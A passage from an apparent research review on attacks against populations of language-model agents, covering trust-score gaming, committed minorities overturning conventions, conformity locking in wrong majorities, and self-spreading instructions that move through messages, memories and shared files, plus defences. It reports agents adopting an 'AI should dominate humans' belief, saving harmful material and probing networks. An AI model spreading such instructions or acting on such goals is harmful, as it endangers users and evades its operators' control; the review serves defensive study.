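An adversary that gets all ten test questions right scores 1, higher than an honest agent that makes mistakes. Since all agents are instructed to follow the highest scores, the defence leads them to follow the adversary. This is the trust-building cheat from the section on trust rules, and here it did far more damage than an adversary did when there was no defence.

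For the last column, the owner also updated the scores on a random fifth of the later questions. The paper's conclusion that trust scores hold up against an adaptive attacker if updates continue seems too generous. For three of the five models, the adaptive attacker still did better against this defence than an ordinary attacker did against no defence. The defence also requires a central owner who can slip in questions with known answers, and agents with different owners on an open platform would not normally have one.

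Making sound agents more stubborn or more persuasive also reduced the attack's success in most cases. But stubborn agents find it harder to agree, and they defend a wrong initial answer as firmly as a right one.

### The naming game

Some questions have no correct answer to return to. In the naming game, for example, pairs of agents try to choose the same name. The groups of 24 agents in the first section did this with letters.

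Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired agents at random, gave each 100 points if they chose the same name and took away 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions, but the instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a population. The agents learned quickly from single encounters. In one test with Llama 3.1, an agent kept a name after a match 99% of the time and dropped it after a mismatch 97% of the time.

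Although no name was better than another, some were more likely to win. Llama 3.1 agents chose M 85% of the time after two failures, first saying M to a partner who said Q and then saying Q to a partner who said M. With the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time. Agents with no memory chose both letters about equally often, so testing agents one at a time would not have revealed the preference. Ashery and colleagues call the usual winner the strong convention and its rival the weak one.

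To test how firmly a group holds a convention, researchers filled every agent's memory with agreement on one name, then introduced committed agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the language model and on which name the group started with. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker of the two conventions with no committed agents present. Similar experiments with humans found a threshold of 25%, and theoretical models give 10% to 40%.

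The two ends of the range are not quite comparable. The 2% comes from Llama 3 in groups of 48, where it is a single agent, and those agents remembered only three interactions. The 67% comes from Llama 2 in groups of 24, where it is 16 agents and no longer a minority. The range still shows that the human figure of 25% is a poor default for AI agents, and that a modeller should test both conventions, because a group that holds one firmly may give up the other almost at once.

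Critics have argued that the naming-game results could come from the models' training data, and that it is trivial for an agent to keep using a word that has worked. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that this objection overlooks the group-level effects, including the tipping points. The origin of the behaviour matters less when assessing an attack, because if a few committed agents can turn a population, that population is vulnerable whether or not its agents learned the game in training.

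### Replacing the model with a table

Calling a language model for every move is too expensive with thousands of agents. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, avoided this with policy extraction, which records a model's behaviour in advance. With two names and a memory of five interactions, there are only 1,365 possible memories, including an empty one. The researchers showed each memory to the model and recorded in a table the probability that it would choose each name next. A simulated agent looks up its current memory in the table and draws a name at random with those probabilities.

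The simulations closely matched runs with live models, but the method relies on the game being very simple. With ten names instead of two, there would be more than ten billion possible memories. The simulated agents also can't argue, recognise a partner or notice that someone is trying to manipulate them.

The method can also test the effect of group size, which matters a lot. In small groups, a name that gets ahead early by chance can win even if it is the weak one. In larger groups, these early swings average out and the strong name always wins if the group agrees at all. The group size needed for this ranged from two agents for one combination of model and names to around 10,000 for another. When the names were "straight" and "gay", single Llama agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A trial with two dozen agents may therefore wrongly predict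 which convention a large platform will adopt.

### Where the committed agents sit

The network simulations by Passaro and colleagues in the previous section used these tables, which came from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. The researchers also measured critical mass in populations of 10,000 agents. For each of eleven word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "young" and "old", the agents chose between the two words.

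The network occasionally changed which word won. In fully connected GPT-4o populations, "she" won nearly every run, but when every agent had four contacts, "he" won most runs and did so more often as the population grew. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair where every run reached agreement, though, the same word won most runs on every network.

To measure critical mass, the researchers started with all agents agreeing on one word of a pair, added agents committed to the other word, and ran each case 200 times. They placed the committed agents at the hubs, at random positions or at the positions with the fewest contacts. The table gives the median critical mass across all models, word pairs and starting words.

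| Network | At the hubs | At random | At agents with few contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most unequal (4 to 100 contacts, average 8.6) | 3% | 16% | 35% |
| Nearly equal (average 4.8) | 6% | 13% | 15% |

On the most unequal network, an attacker that can choose its positions needs about a sixth as many agents as one that can't.

In the main simulations, an agent's share of all interactions is proportional to its number of contacts. By a rough calculation from the published distribution of contacts, the median minorities of 3% at hubs, 16% at random and 35% among agents with few contacts each hold about 16% of all link ends. On the nearly equal network, the figure is about 13% for all three placements. This suggests that a minority's influence depends on its share of interactions rather than its share of the population. If so, a simulation should report both, and a platform could make an attack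 from the hubs harder by limiting how often any one agent can interact.

The critical mass also varied widely around the medians. With committed agents at the hubs of the most unequal network, the mean was 9%, three times the median, because some conventions were very hard to overturn. Across all networks and placements, 27 conditions required committed agents to make up at least 95% of the population, while in 15 others the starting convention collapsed on its own. A designer therefore can't treat the 3% median as a safety limit for a particular convention.

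### Do fully mixed tests overstate robustness?

In most earlier tests, every agent could meet every other. Passaro and colleagues warn that such tests can make a population look more robust than it is. The next table compares the median critical mass in a fully connected population and in a network where each agent has four contacts, with the committed agents placed at random in both.

| Model | Convention under attack | Everyone in contact | Four contacts each |
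|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Strong | 17% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | Weak | 10% | 5% |
| Phi-4 | Strong | 29% | 13% |
| Phi-4 | Weak | 26% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | Strong | 44% | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | Weak | 23% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 24% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Weak | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The warning is justified for GPT-4o and Phi-4, and for QwQ's weak conventions, where the fully mixed test overstates the critical mass by a factor of three. This is plausibly because a committed agent meets the same few neighbours repeatedly, so it can turn them before the rest of the population pulls them back. But the Llama model's strong conventions were harder to overturn on the network, and QwQ's strong conventions showed no consistent trend. Fully mixed tests can therefore overstate or understate the critical mass, so a fixed discount would not correct them.

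A more basic limitation is that a test with every agent in contact with every other can't show the effect of attacking hubs, because all positions are equivalent. On the most unequal network, attacking hubs made a bigger difference than the choice of network did for most of the models.

All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the oldest in Ashery and colleagues' experiment is from 2023. These results don't show whether newer models are harder to turn. In that experiment, the least advanced model had the highest critical mass, but the models differ in too many ways for this to count as a trend. The ordering of positions held for every model and word pair, so it seems more likely to carry over to newer models than any percentage. The naming-game studies also share three authors, so an independent replication would be useful.

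### When the majority holds the wrong view

So far this report has treated the majority as something to defend. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, asked whether a group can get stuck on a position that its members would normally reject. They tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, usually in groups of 50. At each step, one agent saw a list of which opinion each of the others supported and chose a side. It had no memory of earlier steps, including its own previous choice.

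For almost every model and pair of opinions, one formula described the chance that an agent chose the first opinion:

P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

The collective opinion *m* is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their own preference for the first opinion.

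Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time, so the group drifts towards it. If 90% of the others support the second opinion, the agent chooses the first only 6% of the time. The turning point is at about 60% support for the second opinion. A large group that starts above this ends up with about 97% supporting the second opinion and stays there, even though its members mildly prefer the first.

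A group can get stuck like this only if β is above 1 and the size of *h* is below

√(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β.

With a β of 2, the limit is about 0.27, so an *h* of 0.3 would bring the group back from any starting point. De Marzo and colleagues tested the condition on groups that started with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, and it correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that recovered. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met the condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

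The group can also keep the attacker's opinion after an attack ends. In the worked example, the equations imply that adding 15 stubborn agents to 50 regular ones would push the group from the favoured opinion to the other. After the stubborn agents leave, the regular agents reinforce the new opinion in one another. By the same calculation, an owner who notices the change could reverse it with about 6 stubborn agents on the favoured side.

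In one experiment, 35 stubborn agents permanently changed the opinion of a group of 50 regular agents on a question about gender and biological sex. That is 35 out of 85 agents, hardly the "small numbers of adversarial agents" described in the abstract. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present. For some other opinion pairs, fewer than one stubborn agent for every ten regular ones was enough. The researchers also point out that agents react to the opinions they see, so a minority too small to reach the threshold in numbers can still pass it by posting more than its share. This fits the calculation above for the naming game.

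In this study, "misaligned" means only that a group supports the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. The opinion pairs include cats against dogs and pizza against pasta. The agents saw one another's positions but no reasons for them, and the settings allowed little or no reasoning before an answer. An agent with nothing else to go on may reasonably follow the crowd. It is unknown whether the groups would stay stuck if members could argue, remember their own views or check facts. Rewording the instructions preserved the S-shaped curve but could move individual opinion pairs into or out of the vulnerable region.

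Even so, the finding complicates the claim that a settled majority protects a population, because the conformity that helps a majority withstand a few bad agents also keeps a bad majority in place. Within three model families, the larger model usually followed the majority more closely, so improving the models may strengthen both effects.

### What a guarantee requires

All of these thresholds were measured on particular models in particular settings. Control engineers who study resilient consensus instead prove that bad agents cannot take over if certain conditions hold. In a well-known 2013 result, LeBlanc and colleagues considered agents that each hold a number, such as a temperature reading, and try to agree on a single value.

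Each agent assumes that at most F of its neighbours are bad. In every round, it discards the F highest values above its own and the F lowest values below its own. If there are fewer than F values on either side, it discards all the values on that side. It then averages the remaining values with its own. In the three-agent example with F = 1, B and C would discard A's value of 1 every round and stay at 0.

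The sound agents are guaranteed to converge on a value within the range of their own starting values, whatever the bad agents do, if no sound agent has more than F bad neighbours and the network is sufficiently well connected. Specifically, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one agent in one of the groups must have 2F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. A star network fails this test because its outer agents hear only from the centre. An outer agent that discards its most extreme neighbour may therefore hear from nobody.

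Limiting how many bad neighbours each agent can have is much stricter than limiting the number of bad agents overall. If 1% of 10,000 agents are bad and placed at random, and each agent has four contacts, about six agents will have two or more bad neighbours. The guarantee for F = 1 then no longer applies, even though the damage might be slight. If 16% are bad, which is the median critical mass for random placement on the most unequal network, about 12% of agents in this four-contact network would exceed the limit. A single bad hub brings every agent connected to it to the limit of one bad neighbour, and a party with Sybil identities can give a chosen agent any number of bad neighbours.

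The proof also assumes that sound agents follow the rule exactly. A language model told to ignore extreme views might still adopt one, so ordinary software would have to discard extreme messages before they reach the model. This is easy with numbers but harder with opinions, because the software must first decide which ones are extreme. The rule also discards outliers without checking whether they are right, so it can remove the only correct answer.

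A simulation can connect the two approaches by recording how many bad neighbours each sound agent has. The proof covers every strategy that bad agents might try, provided that no sound agent has more bad neighbours than the limit allows, the network is well enough connected, and the software enforces the rule. If some sound agents exceed the limit, the simulation provides only a measured threshold, which applies only to the models, conventions and attacks tested.

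## Using language models as the simulated agents

The epidemic formulas assume that agents pass on harm at a fixed rate, and the guarantees for resilient consensus assume that sound agents follow a rule exactly, but language models do neither reliably. A modeller can still code the agents as simple rules, or can put a live language model behind each agent and let it read messages, use tools and decide what to do. Live models make the agents more realistic but the simulation smaller and harder to repeat.

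### What live models cost

Passaro and colleagues could simulate 100,000 agents because their program looked up each choice in a table of recorded behaviour. Live agents need a call to the model at every step. Inc. Russia reports on an experiment in which the company Emergence AI ran eight simulated towns of ten agents each, with most of the towns running for 16 days. The experiment used over 850,000 model calls and nearly 50 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, or about 600 million tokens per agent, with each town run once.

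Short runs can be cheap, though. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies personal assistants whose users pass files to one another. Based on the paper's published costs, one run of a small workflow costs roughly 2 to 10 cents in calls to the tested model, so a modeller can afford hundreds of repeats.

A coded simulation repeats exactly when it starts from the same random seed, but one that runs live language models usually doesn't, and the models themselves may change. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the same attack on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave inconsistent results depending on which company hosted the model. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, one defence prevented the harmful outcome in 78% of runs with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and in 100% with the August version. A result for "GPT-4o" therefore means little without the exact version, the host and the date.

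In return, live agents do things that a modeller would not have thought to code. In the experiments below, some compromised agents failed to pass on the harm for reasons that a rule with a fixed chance of transmission does not include. Some noticed old task files and went back to work, and others met a well-prepared agent that talked them out of it.

But live models make only the agents realistic, not their situation. An agent that starts with no task and a stranger waiting to talk may behave quite differently from one that is busy with a task. A sensible compromise is to use live models to measure how often each outcome occurs when two agents meet, then use those rates in a coded simulation of the whole population.

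### Ideas that agents pass on

In 2024, Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* showed that harmful instructions could copy themselves between connected language-model agents. Later experiments test how far such material spreads and which agents resist it.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas and goals that lead the agents adopting them to spread them further. In their first set-up, six agents worked on a shared software project for 30 turns each. One agent started with instructions to hold and spread a belief, and could only send messages. The other five had coding tasks. The experiment used two mostly benign beliefs, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, and two harmful ones, that one country should dominate the world and that AI systems should dominate humans.

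At the end, the program told each agent that its context was about to disappear and gave it one last turn to write in its memory file. Another language model scored the file from 0 to 3 for how clearly it advocated the belief, and only a 3 counted as adoption. This strict measure excludes agents that only discussed the belief politely, but it can also make an agent that fails to take notes look like one that resists. DeepSeek V3.2 scored low on AI welfare because it wrote nothing to memory, which the researchers attributed mainly to limited ability.

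The benign beliefs spread more easily than the harmful ones. DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model adopted the belief in AI dominance, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. Adopting the belief didn't always lead to serious action. Gemini agents often wrote files to preserve or spread it, but probed the surrounding computer network in only 1 of 20 runs.

The researchers also compared two networks. In the first, the first agent could message everyone. In the second, it could message only one agent, which could then message the rest, and adoption was much lower. This is consistent with a single link being a bottleneck, but the researchers had refined their attacks on the first network, so part of the difference may be due to the attacks being poorly suited to the second.

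Their other set-up was a chain of brief meetings. Two agents exchanged messages over ten turns each and then lost all memory of the conversation, so an idea could survive only in their files. Agents that had adopted the idea then met new agents, and this repeated for up to ten generations.

In the chain, spreading an idea was distinct from believing it. Some beliefs changed with each retelling until little of the original remained, but agents still passed on the altered versions just as often. A simulation that tracked only the original belief would have recorded the outbreak as over.

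The most successful attacks in the chain asked agents to carry out an action, such as creating an advertising file or running an unknown program. Where a carrier had stored the instruction mattered a great deal:

| Where the carrier stored it | Share of carriers | Passed it on | Carrier failed to spread it | New agent did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In its standing instructions | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
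| In another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

On average, a carrier passed the instruction on in about half of its meetings, so R is half the number of new agents it meets. If it met 10 new agents, R would be 5 and the required coverage would be 80%. These estimates are probably high for ordinary agents, because the researchers had selected the attacks that spread best and the agents could edit their own standing instructions, which not every system allows.

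The ranking of models also changed. GPT-5.4, which had resisted the harmful belief in the team, was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 to the action attacks in the chain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, and even the agent that started with the attack in its instructions refused to spread it and warned its partner. The attacks were refined on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so other models may look safer than they would against attacks made for them.

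Agents with no defined role were more susceptible, while agents with tasks spread ideas less, mainly because they got distracted. Agents were also more suspicious when they believed they were on a social network. In a local copy of a social platform for agents, the same search methods did not produce an idea that spread successfully, but a version that relied partly on a conventional computer virus did moderately well with Gemini 3 Flash.

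### A warning that nearly stopped the spread

Papadopoulos and colleagues then added a paragraph to the new agents' standing instructions, warning them about self-spreading patterns of thought. In the chain, this warning made the agents almost completely immune.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried to develop attacks that would beat the warning but failed, and they call for stronger searches to test it. How reassuring the failure is depends on how hard they tried, because an effective attack can take thousands of trial runs to find. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, after nearly 600 trial runs, attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna spread from a first assistant to a second in only about 10% of runs, and the rate stayed near zero for roughly another 1,500. The search then gradually improved and met its target after 4,002 trial runs.

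In many cases, a warned agent also persuaded its compromised partner to remove the harmful instruction, which could protect other agents by stopping the partner from spreading it. Suppose a carrier meets four agents in turn and passes the instruction to each unwarned one with a probability of 0.5. R is 2, so the usual formula requires warning half of the agents. If a warned agent also cures the carrier half the time, the required coverage falls to about 35%. This cure rate is invented, but a live experiment could measure it.

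The chain experiment doesn't show this benefit, because every new agent in the warning test received the warning. Warning only half of them wouldn't do much to show it. To keep the experiment manageable, the researchers fixed the number of meetings in each generation and divided them among the latest carriers, so every new agent meets a carrier, however few carriers are left. The risk to unwarned agents would therefore stay the same, even if most of them would never meet a carrier in a real population.

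### Security at the expense of cooperation

An agent that rejects every message is immune to harmful ones but cannot cooperate with other agents, so *Multi-Agent Security Tax* measured both security and cooperation. It simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents in different roles. After the work had begun, one agent received a harmful instruction, and the run counted as a failure if any agent ordered the laboratory robot to carry out a dangerous reaction.

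The researchers tested four defences on five OpenAI models. Two were instructions, one to beware of suspicious messages and the other to also act against their spread. The other two were false memories of handling a harmful request safely, one by refusing it and the other by refusing it and warning colleagues. In a separate test, they gave agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how many the agents accepted.

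| Defence given to every agent | Runs without the harmful outcome | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to be wary | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to be wary and stop the spread | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The two instructions improved security but made the agents much less cooperative, while the false memories barely reduced cooperation on this measure. The warning in *Mind Viruses* resembles the instructions more than the memories, so it may also reduce cooperation. Before adopting it, an owner should check whether warned agents still accept unusual requests from honest colleagues.

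Each security figure is an average over 180 runs. By a rough calculation, the rise from 76.7% to 83.3% could be due to chance, but the rise from 76.7% to 90.0% probably isn't. The better instruction's 87.8% is too close to 90.0% to rank the two defences. The defences differ much more clearly in their cooperation results.

Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With GPT-4o mini, a memory of only refusing left security at 50%, but adding the warning to colleagues raised it to 86%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, agents whose memory included the warning were less secure than agents with no defence (81% versus 86%). All five models date from 2024, so the percentages themselves are a poor guide to current systems.

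The improvement could come entirely from each agent resisting on its own, because every agent had the defence and the researchers measured whether the laboratory as a whole came to harm. The 90.0% therefore does not establish herd immunity, even though the best defence encourages agents to warn one another.

The laboratory would allow a better test of whether defended agents protect an undefended one. The researchers never gave the harmful instruction first to the robot engineer, because that agent was very likely to carry it out directly. They could leave the engineer undefended, give the memory to the other six agents and see whether the engineer caused the accident less often.

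### Repairing compromised agents

A guard can look for compromised agents and repair them, instead of making agents resistant in advance. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *INFA-GUARD* that earlier guards focused on the original attackers and overlooked the originally sound agents that those attackers had compromised.

They tested this by letting attackers act in only one round and then following the discussion. After three rounds, attacks were more successful when the guard dealt only with the original attackers than when it also treated the agents they had compromised. The difference was 11% for attacks through memory and 30% for attacks through tools. Some of the harm evidently no longer depended on the original attackers, as in an epidemic.

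Their guard uses a trained detector that considers both the messages and who is in contact with whom. Agents become compromised only through contact, so the detector rates a compromised agent's neighbours as more likely to be compromised, and lowers its estimate for an agent that seems compromised but has only sound neighbours. The guard replaces attackers with copies of a sound agent. A language model removes harmful content from the replies of agents that attackers have turned, so these agents can recover as sound messages come to dominate the discussion.

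In five tests with GPT-4o-mini, the average attack success rate after three rounds fell from 45% to 11%. With Qwen3-235B it fell from 41% to 10%. An earlier guard, G-Safeguard, lowered these averages to 17% and 15%, so treating the turned agents separately accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

Unlike a warning, this defence lowers R in the epidemic formula by shortening the time an agent stays compromised, without making any agent more resistant. In the earlier example, R is 3 and an agent stays compromised for ten rounds. If a guard repairs it after three rounds, R falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out.

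Early repair should therefore protect other agents, but the published comparison doesn't show how much. The guard watched the whole group, and its success rates combine the agents it repaired with any that were protected by a neighbour's repair. A better test would let the guard treat only half of the agents and would measure the outcomes for the rest. This limit would also be realistic on an open platform, where no single guard can read every message or replace another owner's agent.

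### Assistants linked only by files

Agents can spread harm through shared files, even when they can't talk to each other. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each assistant served one user, had a private memory and could not message other assistants. But users asked their assistants to read and write files that other users' assistants later read. A harmful instruction could move from a file into an assistant's memory, and then into a new file.

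The main experiment used 36 small workflows with 3 to 12 assistants and one harmful file at the start. Three larger workflows had 30 assistants and three harmful files. An assistant counted as reached if its memory contained the harmful goal.

| Model | Assistants reached, small workflows | Chance that reading a harmful file compromises an assistant | Assistants reached, large workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
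| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 69% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 76% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 94% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 90–100% |

Limited contact with harmful files slowed the spread more than the assistants' resistance did. An assistant that read a harmful file usually became compromised, but only 18% to 55% of reads by sound assistants, depending on the model, involved such a file. In the large workflows, the number of compromised assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps for most models, rather than exponentially. Compromised assistants could pass on harm only when a user asked for a file that someone else would read.

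A few assistants and files accounted for most of the spread. In the large workflows, 53% of compromised assistants compromised nobody else, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of all transmissions. The three biggest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. But among assistants with at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected ones became compromised, compared with 92% of the others. Almost every active assistant had encountered a harmful file by the end, so having few contacts mainly delayed exposure.

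The high totals in the large workflows, and an early R between 1.3 and 2.1, partly reflect how the workflows were designed, so they do not predict how far an attack would spread in a real office. The designers wanted outbreaks that would neither die out nor take over trivially. They therefore placed 65% to 80% of assistants within three hand-offs of a starting point and made sure that harm could reach each assistant through two to six independent files.

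The attack also depended on an outside service that restored the harmful content whenever an assistant sent it a file. In a test without this service, on a different model, one harmful file fully compromised only 21% of assistants. Most of the time the harmful instruction was lost, it was because assistants that still had it in memory left it out of the new files they wrote. Restricting outside connections may therefore let an owner reduce the spread considerably, even if the model is still as easy to fool.

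Files pose a particular problem for herd immunity. In the epidemic models, a chain of infection ends when it reaches a resistant agent, but in these simulations an assistant that resists a harmful file leaves it in circulation. In one run, the first assistant to read a harmful file was unaffected, but three others later read it and were compromised. Those three and the assistants compromised through them made up 25 of the run's 28 cases.

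Protecting assistants still helps, because protected ones don't write new harmful files, but the old files need screening too. *Share-Borne AI Virus* suggests starting with the most widely shared files. A general-purpose classifier flagged every harmful memory from the main attack, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. This shows that such a filter can recognise harmful memories, but it doesn't show what happens to unprotected assistants when others use the filter.

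### Why short runs overstate immunity

In Emergence AI's towns, agents worked for digital money, voted, made tools and kept long-term memories. Seven towns each used a single language model, and the eighth used a mixture. The first attack came between the fourth and seventh days and was meant to get agents to follow harmful instructions. Inc. Russia reports that agents in all seven towns that faced it recognised the threat and warned the others.

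Some agents continued to interact with the harmful material, and in several cases they saved it to long-term memory as useful technical information. About 46 hours after the attack ended, one agent tried a harmful link again. Techno-Science points out that a check immediately after the attack could have suggested that the problem was solved.

If an agent has a 1% chance per hour of using a harmful address in its memory, a two-hour test has a 2% chance of catching this and a 46-hour test has a 37% chance. An agent with harmful content in its memory should therefore count as compromised even if it is behaving well. The modeller should inspect agents' memories and files at the end of a run, as well as their actions. Counting the warnings sent does not replace either check.

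Similarly, in one large workflow in the file-sharing study, the spread from one of the starting files stopped at step 11 and resumed at step 34, compromising five more assistants. The small workflows lasted only 10 to 20 steps, so the same pause there would have looked like the end of the outbreak.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* tries to correct for this with a method from medical statistics. The analysis counts an outcome as unknown, instead of counting the chain as dead, if the run ends within three steps of the chain reaching its greatest length or if every assistant is compromised. This changes the results a lot for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where the outcome was unknown in 65 of 69 runs. But a chain that had paused for 23 steps would still count as dead, so even the corrected figures may understate how long harm can last.

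Short runs can also miss recovery. On the tenth day, every agent in the towns saw a forged memo about a law that would shut them down, and in every town agents began to act before anyone checked it. DeepSeek agents published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, and Claude agents after two days, so a one-day test would have recorded only the DeepSeek correction. The false story kept circulating in the DeepSeek town even after the correction. Because the memo reached everyone at once from outside, protecting some agents couldn't have kept it from the others, though it might have limited how much they repeated it.

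Techno-Science reports that none of the eight towns resisted all three kinds of attack, the third of which exposed agents' private memories. But according to Inc. Russia, the town running on Grok failed on its fourth day when its agents ran out of energy, so its result isn't evidence about resistance. The other models had one town each, which is too few to rank them. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* describes an earlier, similar design, in which five towns had identical roles and starting conditions and differed only in their model. It also says that long-term coordination tends either to lock in or to fail outright. If so, a small early accident could decide a town's outcome, which makes a single run especially unreliable.

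### The test that is still missing

None of these live-model studies shows indirect protection. *Mind Viruses* and *Multi-Agent Security Tax* gave their defences to every agent that could benefit, INFA-GUARD monitored the whole group, and the file-sharing and town experiments tested no defence on a running population. At most, the results show that a defence protects the agents or groups that have it. *Cowpox* comes closer to testing indirect protection, since it reported an "immune barrier" that spared additional agents.

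The 30-assistant file-sharing workflows would be a good setting for a herd immunity test. The modeller could choose ten assistants at random, excluding those that start with harmful files, and never protect them. The modeller would then protect none, a third, two thirds or all of the others, chosen at random, while keeping the users' requests the same, and measure the share of the ten that become compromised at each level of coverage. Using the same ten throughout means that differences in their contacts can't explain a fall in risk.

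Unprotected assistants should receive a neutral paragraph of the same length as the warning, since any added text might change how a model behaves. The modeller should also record how often protected assistants cure others, how many harmful files remain at the end, and whether all the assistants still do their ordinary work.

This doesn't have to be expensive. The large workflows are about ten times the size of the small ones, so a run might cost between 20 cents and a dollar at the prices in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. Running each of the four coverage levels 100 times would cost roughly $80 to $400 in calls to the tested model. Stronger models and longer runs would cost more, but the price of live models doesn't explain why none of these studies left some agents unprotected and counted what happened to them.

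## Testing a claim that trust emerged on its own

Agents run by a live language model may trust one another from the first message because of habits the model learned in training. This makes it hard to show that trust is emergent, meaning that it arose from the agents' interaction and not from rules someone wrote for them. High scores under a designed rule such as EigenTrust are not enough to show this, because the designer decided how good conduct turns into trust.

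Agents need a way to learn about their partners, the freedom to refuse a deal, and payoffs under which trust can be worthwhile. The modeller must remove anything that would produce trust regardless of how partners behave. Payoffs can do this if an agent gains more by trusting than by refusing, even when the partner cheats. Instructions can do it by asking agents to cooperate or by including an example of a generous answer. Selection can do it too. For example, if the program removes the agents with the fewest completed deals, cautious agents disappear even when caution saved them money.

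### The trust game

*The N-Player Trust Game and its Replicator Dynamics* (Abbass, Greenwood and Petraki, 2018) describes a simple version of the standard test. If a truster refuses to deal with a trustee, each gets $5. If the truster accepts, an honest trustee takes $15 and leaves the truster $10, while a dishonest one takes $25 and leaves nothing. On average, trusting earns more than refusing only if more than half of trustees are honest, and in a single game every trustee earns more by cheating. Lasting trust therefore needs something beyond the single game, such as memory or reputation. But if the modeller added a $6 refund for cheated trusters, trusting would earn more than refusing with any trustee, and we would learn nothing about the agents from widespread trust.

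In another version, the truster sends part of its money, the program triples that amount, and the trustee chooses how much to return. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), people send about half of their money on average and get back about 37% of the gains. If "gains" means the tripled sum, someone who sends $6 gets back $6.66, so people make only a small profit by trusting.

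Abbass and colleagues extended the game to a whole population of investors, trustworthy trustees and untrustworthy trustees. Each investor pays in one unit, and the trustees share the money equally. A trustworthy trustee returns R₁ times what it received and keeps the same amount for itself. An untrustworthy one keeps R₂ times what it received and returns nothing. With x₁ investors, x₂ trustworthy trustees and x₃ untrustworthy ones, the earnings are

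- investor: R₁x₂/(x₂ + x₃) − 1
- trustworthy trustee: R₁x₁/(x₂ + x₃)
- untrustworthy trustee: R₂x₁/(x₂ + x₃)

where R₂ is larger than R₁ but smaller than 2R₁. Cheating therefore pays the cheat but reduces the total wealth.

With R₁ = 6 and R₂ = 8, values from the paper, and a population of 60 investors, 30 trustworthy trustees and 10 untrustworthy ones, an investor earns 3.5, a trustworthy trustee 9 and an untrustworthy one 12. Players copy more successful strategies, so a strategy spreads if it earns more than the population average, which is 6 here. Both kinds of trustee therefore become more common and investors rarer. Untrustworthy trustees always earn a third more than trustworthy ones, so their share of the trustees keeps growing. Once fewer than one trustee in six is trustworthy, investors lose money.

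In the paper's equations, investors die out if there are any untrustworthy players at the start. With none, the population settles at about 45% investors and 55% trustworthy trustees, but a single faulty agent could start the decline. Some trustworthy trustees remain after the investors are gone, because nobody gains by switching strategy once there is no money to share. A modeller who counted only trustworthy agents could therefore find a large share of them and miss that no investors were left.

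The collapse results from the rules, just as trust would if the rules included a refund. Investors can't see who cheated them or avoid that trustee next time. *To Trust or Not to Trust* (2023) identifies two other assumptions in such games, that investors must trust and that they can become trustees by imitation. Its model lets investors refuse to trust and has them learn only from other investors. The outcome then depends on the shape of the payoffs and on outside incentives, and rewarding trustees can be enough to sustain trust.

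Records could also allow trust to survive. Cheating becomes unprofitable here once investors recognise untrustworthy trustees and refuse them money more than a quarter of the time, by the calculation for shared reputation in the first section.

### How often agents must know the record

Researchers usually study reputation with the donor game. In each round, one agent can pay a cost c to give another a benefit b. The two may never meet again, so a donor gains only if helping improves its record and leads others to help it later. One simple record is the image score, which rises when an agent helps and falls when it refuses.

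Suppose donors help everyone except agents they know to have a bad record, and let q be the chance that a donor knows its partner's record. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a helper earns b − c. A cheat pays nothing and gets help only from donors that don't know its record, so it earns (1 − q)b. Helping is the better strategy if

q > c/b.

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4, helping earns more than cheating only if agents know the record more than a quarter of the time. If they know it 20% of the time (q = 0.2), a cheat earns 3.2 and a helper earns 3. At q = 0.3, the cheat earns 2.8 and the helper still earns 3.

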